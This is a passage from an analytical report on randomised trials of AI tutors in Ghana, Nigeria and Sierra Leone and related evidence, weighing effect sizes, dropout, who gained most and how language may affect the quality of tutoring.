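de Barros (2023) ran the Haryana trial in 240 Indian secondary schools. The technology was meant to support teachers, but it made their teaching worse, and de Barros suggests that they were still adjusting to it. The private-school trial, by de Barros and colleagues (2021), shows that extra practice may do nothing for students who are already keeping up. Muralidharan and Singh mention the Brazilian result, and also a video-based programme in Pakistan that helped when it trained and involved teachers and did harm when it did not.

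The effect of a software lesson probably depends more on what it replaces than on whether it replaces anything. A student four years behind the textbook loses little by missing an ordinary lesson, while one with a good teacher could lose a lot. The same should apply to AI tutors, since this loss depends on the school and not on how the software writes its replies.

Voluntary use of AI tutors is likely to be low too. Students in Delhi missed two in five sessions even when their places were free, and use in Rajasthan fell when there were fewer lab assistants. Weekly engagement with the phone tutors was higher, at 70% to 80%, probably because the tutor rang the child. Most AI tutors wait for the student to write, as Khanmigo did in Tennessee, where students seldom used it. Even an AI tutor that starts the conversation would be easier to ignore than a teacher on the phone.

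Matching the student's level should help with an AI tutor too, but a language model doesn't do it automatically. A student who pastes in an eighth-grade problem will usually get an eighth-grade explanation, even if the student's real difficulty is division. The developer has to make the tutor test for gaps in earlier material and fill them, as Mindspark and the phone tutors did.

Mindspark's even gains across students may not carry over to AI tutors. Everyone who used Mindspark got exercises and explanations that people had written and tested beforehand. An AI tutor's accuracy can vary with the language, the dialect and what it knows about the student, so researchers can infer little from a trial in English about how much students would learn from the same tutor in Telugu. But an AI tutor can answer questions that nobody foresaw, which neither Mindspark nor Peru's laptops could do. The laptops'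 failure is therefore weak evidence against AI tutors, though it is a good reason to decide how teachers will use devices before buying them.

With an AI tutor, time on the software may also become a less reliable sign of learning. In Rajasthan, students' gains were proportional to the time they spent on Mindspark, so the state could monitor the programme cheaply from its usage records. An hour of recorded use of an AI tutor could mean that a student worked through hints or copied answers. To tell the difference, a ministry would have to read a sample of the conversations in every language its students use.

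## Trials of AI tutors in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone

Researchers have tested AI tutors in randomised trials in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In each trial, students who had the tutor ended 0.24 to 0.36 standard deviations ahead of students who did not. In the two trials that reported results for different kinds of students, those who were already doing well gained most.

| | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
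|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Rori, on WhatsApp | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini |
| Students | Grades 3 to 8, 11 schools | First year of senior secondary, 9 schools | Grades 7 and 8, 12 schools |
| Subject | Mathematics | English | Mathematics |
| Language of the tutor | Not stated | English | Mostly English |
| Time offered | 1 hour a week, February to August 2023 | 18 hours in 6 weeks, June and July 2024 | 12 hours in 8 weeks, October to December 2025 |
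| Comparison group | Study hall without the tutor | No after-school sessions | Ordinary mathematics lessons |
| Students tested at the end | 477 | 759 | 1,637 |
| Effect on the subject | 0.36 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Who gained most | Not reported | Stronger, better-off and female students | Stronger students and grade 8 |

### Rori in Ghana

Rising Academies, the school network that created Rori, runs all 11 schools in the Ghanaian trial. Henkel and colleagues randomly assigned five schools to use the tutor during study hall and six to carry on as before. Every student took the same 35-question test at the start and end. Average scores rose by 5.1 questions in the Rori schools and 2.1 in the others, a difference of three questions, or 0.36 SD.

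This result is less certain than its reported significance suggests. Henkel and colleagues calculated significance as if they had assigned students individually, but they assigned whole schools, and students in the same school share teachers and other influences. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in students' progress, the 477 students would provide only about as much information as 90 individually assigned students, and the gain would fall just short of the usual standard for significance.

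Another 160 students took the first test but missed the second, mostly because of irregular attendance. They had lower starting scores on average, so the trial gives the weakest evidence about struggling students. Some older students had perfect scores at the start, so their scores could not rise, which may have hidden part of the benefit. The test covered only material from grades 3 to 5, so the trial doesn't show whether Rori helps with harder topics.

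The trial also can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of extra practice, because students with Rori spent an hour of study hall a week on mathematics and the other students had no particular reason to do the same. Rori follows a fixed curriculum of short lessons and uses language models to interpret what students write and to chat about their goals, so a tutor that writes every explanation itself might do better or worse.

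### Copilot in Benin City

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, describe a World Bank trial in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. They chose nine public schools that had computer labs and invited first-year senior secondary students, who are usually about 15. About 52% of those eligible signed up. The researchers offered 657 of these students, chosen by lottery, twelve 90-minute sessions after school, while the other 671 got no extra lessons.

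Students worked in pairs at a computer. Each session covered a topic from the English curriculum and began with a prompt that the teacher handed out. The prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers, and used names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria. Teachers walked around to keep the conversations on topic. Power cuts and lost connections were common, but students could use the chatbot in most sessions. Lottery winners attended 72% of the time on average.

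The most quoted result, a gain of 0.31 SD, comes from a test that also covered knowledge of AI and basic digital skills.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 SD |
| English questions | 0.24 SD |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 SD |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 SD |
| The school's own English exam | 0.21 SD |

Students who use a chatbot for six weeks will probably learn something about chatbots even if it tutors them badly, so the English score is the better measure of tutoring. The school exam is useful confirmation because it covered more than the sessions did and the schools ran it independently of the researchers.

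Dropout is the trial's main weakness. Only 64% of the lottery winners and 50% of the other students took the final test. If the extra winners who turned up were the best scorers, the comparison overstates the effect. Removing the top 22% of tested winners would leave equal shares of both groups and, if scores follow a bell curve, lower the winners' average by about 0.38 SD, more than the entire effect. De Simone and colleagues report that the effects stayed positive and significant under a correction of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with the published dropout figures unless they applied it to a different sample. They also gave more weight to students who resembled the dropouts, and the results barely changed.

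The result also depends heavily on one school, which supplied a third of the students. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is only marginally significant. But some teachers let comparison-group students into the sessions, which would make the measured effect too small.

Students with better earlier exam results gained more, and so did students from better-off homes. Poorer students still benefited, but De Simone and colleagues think inexperience may have held them back, because for many of them this was one of their first times using a computer. Girls gained more than boys, but the researchers advise caution because a girls-only school with low starting scores seems to have influenced this result.

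The programme cost about $48 per student and raised English scores by about 0.005 SD per dollar, compared with 0.029 SD for the telephone tutoring in the previous section. Much of the cost went on one-off work such as writing the materials. Adding another student would cost about $9, which would raise the gain to 0.026 SD per dollar. Rori, at $5 a year, would be more cost-effective than either if its effect holds up in a larger trial.

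De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming every session adds as much as those in the first six weeks. Even the lower figure is larger than any effect in the previous section, and students would probably run out of easy gains long before reaching it.

### Gemini in Port Loko

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the largest of the three trials, which the company ran with Fab AI, an organisation that works on AI for students who are learning the least. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini app feature that uses questions to lead students towards an answer.

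Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. Those in the Gemini classes then replaced two of the four weekly mathematics lessons with Gemini lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had learned. One student in each pair typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles the next lesson. Extra time on mathematics might explain the results in Ghana and Nigeria, but it cannot explain this one, because the Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones.

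An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The true effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

This figure adjusts for starting scores, which were about 0.17 SD lower in the Gemini classes. Without the adjustment, the effect is 0.216 SD and the interval includes zero. Such adjustments are standard and usually make an estimate more precise, but the evidence would be stronger if the result did not depend on one. Dropout was a much smaller problem than in Nigeria. Google's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record the plans and outcomes of trials, lists dropout as unrelated to the use of Gemini. In the full report, slightly more students stayed to the end in the Gemini classes (93.3%)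 than in the others (90.7%).

Students used the tutor more than Google expected. Classes spent an average of about 15 hours with it, compared with the 12 requested, and 69% of students reached 12 hours. Google estimates that 12 hours of use raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations.

Google also describes the average effect of 0.258 SD as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which assumes that a typical year of progress is only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The comparison classes' scores hardly changed during the nine-week trial. The same gain would count as fewer years in a school system where students normally learn more, so "years of learning" can make a tutor look most impressive where ordinary lessons are weakest.

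### Who gained most in Sierra Leone

Google tested whether the effect depended on a student's starting mathematics score. If *z* is that score in standard deviations, the estimated effect is:

0.250 + 0.195*z*

The zero point is very close to the average starting score in the trial.

| Starting score (*z*) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.06 SD |
| 0 | 0.25 SD |
| 1 | 0.45 SD |

The gain is clearly greater than zero for a student one SD above the zero point, but not for a student one SD below it, because the published standard errors imply a margin of error of at least 0.10 SD either way. The formula predicts a small loss for students who started below −1.28, roughly one in 15 if starting scores follow a bell curve. But the formula assumes that the effect changes in a straight line with starting score, and few students scored that low, so this prediction is poor evidence that Gemini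 harmed them.

In the same model, the tutor left a wider gap between students than in the comparison classes. Two students who started 2 SD apart would finish, on average, about 0.37 SD apart in the comparison classes and about 0.76 SD apart, twice as far, in the Gemini classes. Gaps on a short test usually shrink on a second one because luck affects the scores.

Students' English reading level made no detectable difference to the estimated effect, which fell by 0.027 SD for each additional SD of reading skill (interval about −0.15 to 0.09). This is surprising, because Guided Learning involves a lot of reading, and 11 of the teachers in Google's focus groups named weak reading and writing as an obstacle. Pair work may have helped, since nine teachers described pairing stronger students with weaker ones, and many poor readers may have had a partner who could read Gemini's replies to them.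 If so, reading could matter much more for a student who uses the tutor alone.

The estimated effects by grade, which appear only in the report's appendix, were −0.078 SD in grade 7 and 0.351 SD in grade 8. The grade 7 estimate is statistically significant by the usual calculation, but that calculation tends to overstate certainty when there are few classes, and only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7. This is too little evidence to conclude that Gemini did harm in grade 7, but there is no sign that it helped, and a ministry planning to use it there would need more evidence. Grade 8 covers the same topics as grade 7 in more depth, so perhaps its students knew enough to make better use of Gemini's questions. Google found no significant differences by gender or age.

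One possible reason stronger students gained more is that teachers set the topic and opening prompt for the whole class, so Gemini usually started from the class's level and not the student's. One teacher said that some students did not know their times tables, which makes a lesson on fractions hard to follow. Mindspark, which chose exercises to match each student's level, produced similar gains for weak and strong students.

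Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading will be the main barriers for students who start behind, though its analysis does not support including reading. Gemini may also have given weaker students worse help. Google cannot check this because students shared devices and it could not match conversations to test scores.

### How Gemini behaved, and who kept it running

Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages during the trial. Another Gemini model classified them, labelling 76.4% of the tutor's messages as guiding questions and 2.1% as direct solutions. Conversations in which students mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 6% in the last. Google did not report how often Gemini's mathematics was correct, and all these figures are averages across all students.

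The teachers' comments suggest that the tutor worked less well for some students. One teacher said that a badly structured question did not always get the answer the student needed. This fits the weaker replies to less fluent English that Zhou and colleagues measured. Three teachers found Gemini's replies too long for poor readers. When Gemini praised students with "Exactly!", some did not know what it meant, and a teacher had to explain that it was praise. Sierra Leonean teachers more often praise students by asking the class to clap.

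In one anecdote from the trial, Gemini offered to switch to Krio, which is widely spoken in Sierra Leone, during a lesson on the laws of indices. The student accepted, and Gemini taught the topic in Krio. The teacher was so surprised that they photographed the screen and called over a member of the trial's staff. Nobody assessed the quality of the Krio or whether the explanation was correct.

That staff member was one of 12 field monitors, one for each school, recruited and trained by the charity EducAid. They charged the devices before lessons, helped when the internet failed and reported cancelled classes. Nine teachers said that unreliable power or internet had disrupted lessons, and one said that the internet normally stayed off until the monitor stepped in. The 0.258 SD effect is therefore for Gemini combined with a trained teacher, a partner, a shared device and someone on site to fix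 things. A school with only the app might get far fewer than 15 hours out of it.

### Trials with smaller gains or losses

All three West African tutors had some protection against giving away answers. In the Turkish trial described earlier, just four sessions with a chatbot without such protection lowered high-school students' later exam scores. The gains in Africa are therefore not a reason to expect benefits from an ordinary chatbot that students use for homework.

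In the two-year Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, the tutor was also set up to coach, but the gains were much smaller. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that being assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and that a full year of active use would have raised them by 0.14 SD. The median student wrote to the tutor on only a third of the days they practised, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. In Sierra Leone, talking to Gemini was the main activity of the lesson, and a teacher checked that students did it. Those students may also have had more to gain, since they were progressing so little in their ordinary lessons.

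None of these trials shows what the AI adds to ordinary practice software, which would be cheaper and give every student the same prewritten explanations. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 American middle-school students, who all used the same practice software, NUMI, but only some with AI support. Students with AI attempted fewer questions and got more of them right, especially after a mistake. On a test a week later, the clearest benefit was for students who had AI support and also had to master each exercise before moving on. That benefit was only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised.

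AI tutors can also do harm in well-equipped institutions. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university, compared sections of the same course with and without an AI tutor. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and reduced activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. Losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university. These students had good internet connections and presumably wrote to the tutor in English, so the circumstances of use can produce unequal results even without language or access problems. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this trial with one in which a little AI-supported practice seemed to help struggling middle-school students.

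Teaching students how to use the tool may prevent some of this. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), an experiment in higher education, found that guidance on using a course's AI assistant raised the chance of passing the exam by 12 percentage points. Gallegos concludes that such guidance matters more than getting students to adopt the assistant. Human supervision is another option. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a research note from Stanford's SCALE initiative, describes two trials in which AI improved results as part of live, chat-based mathematics tutoring. In one of them, a human tutor reviewed the replies that Google's LearnLM wrote. Such supervision is less practical where teachers are scarce, and the tutor would have to read the student's language.

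Evidence from wealthier countries is growing faster than evidence from poorer ones. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 strong causal studies of AI in education, up from 20 in March. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and more than half of the new studies of student tools were American. In one study they describe, people learned most from an AI tool if they were already good at writing prompts and checking the output, which would favour students with more computer experience. The longest follow-up to show lasting gains came about a week after the lessons, so nobody knows whether the gains in Nigeria or Sierra Leone would last a year.

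### Average benefit and equal treatment

None of the trials described here randomly assigned the tutor's language, and none reported separate results for rural and urban students. The Nigerian trial took place in one city, and De Simone and colleagues recommend repeating it in rural schools. Henkel and colleagues chose schools in similar areas of Ghana, and the Sierra Leone trial covered one district. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens educational gaps.

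Equal gains for two groups in a trial would not show that the tutor treated them equally, because a gain also depends on how much students would have learned without the tutor. In the invented example below, the tutor makes more mistakes in Krio than in English.

| School | Learning without the tutor | Learning with the tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town school, good teacher, tutor in English | 0.15 SD | 0.25 SD | 0.10 SD |
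| Village school, teacher often absent, tutor in Krio | 0.02 SD | 0.17 SD | 0.15 SD |

The village students gain more because they had so little to begin with, even though the tutor gives them more wrong explanations. It would be accurate to report that the tutor helped disadvantaged students most, but correcting its Krio would help them further.

Unequal gains can be just as misleading. Two students might get equally accurate and patient replies about adding fractions, but only the one who can already multiply will be able to follow them. This alone could explain the unequal gains in Sierra Leone. If Gemini instead gave weaker students worse explanations, Google would need to change the model. But if the explanations were equally good and started at too high a level, Google could have the tutor check what each student knows first.

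A trial can measure the effect of language more directly by giving everyone the tutor and randomly assigning the language. The quality of ordinary lessons would then not distort the comparison. The students would have to understand both languages reasonably well, as many do in Sierra Leone. With the same precision per class as in Port Loko, this design would need about 125 classes for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between English and Krio. Testing the tutor against ordinary lessons in a separate trial for each language, then comparing the gains, would need about 500.

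Such a trial would show whether students learned less in Krio, but not why. To find out why, researchers would also need to grade a sample of conversations in both languages and link each one to the students who took part. If students shared devices, a code for each pair would be enough to make that link, as long as the school kept a list of who worked together. Google says it wants its future trials to connect what the tutor does to what students learn.

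Governments can look for problems without waiting for a trial. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, proposes tracking how much people use AI in each language and how often they give up or fail to get what they need, and making similar comparisons for remote areas. A ministry could do this with a tutor's usage records. If students who write in Krio abandoned conversations twice as often as those who write in English, the ministry could start by reading the abandoned Krio conversations, though the difference alone would not prove that the Krio replies are worse.
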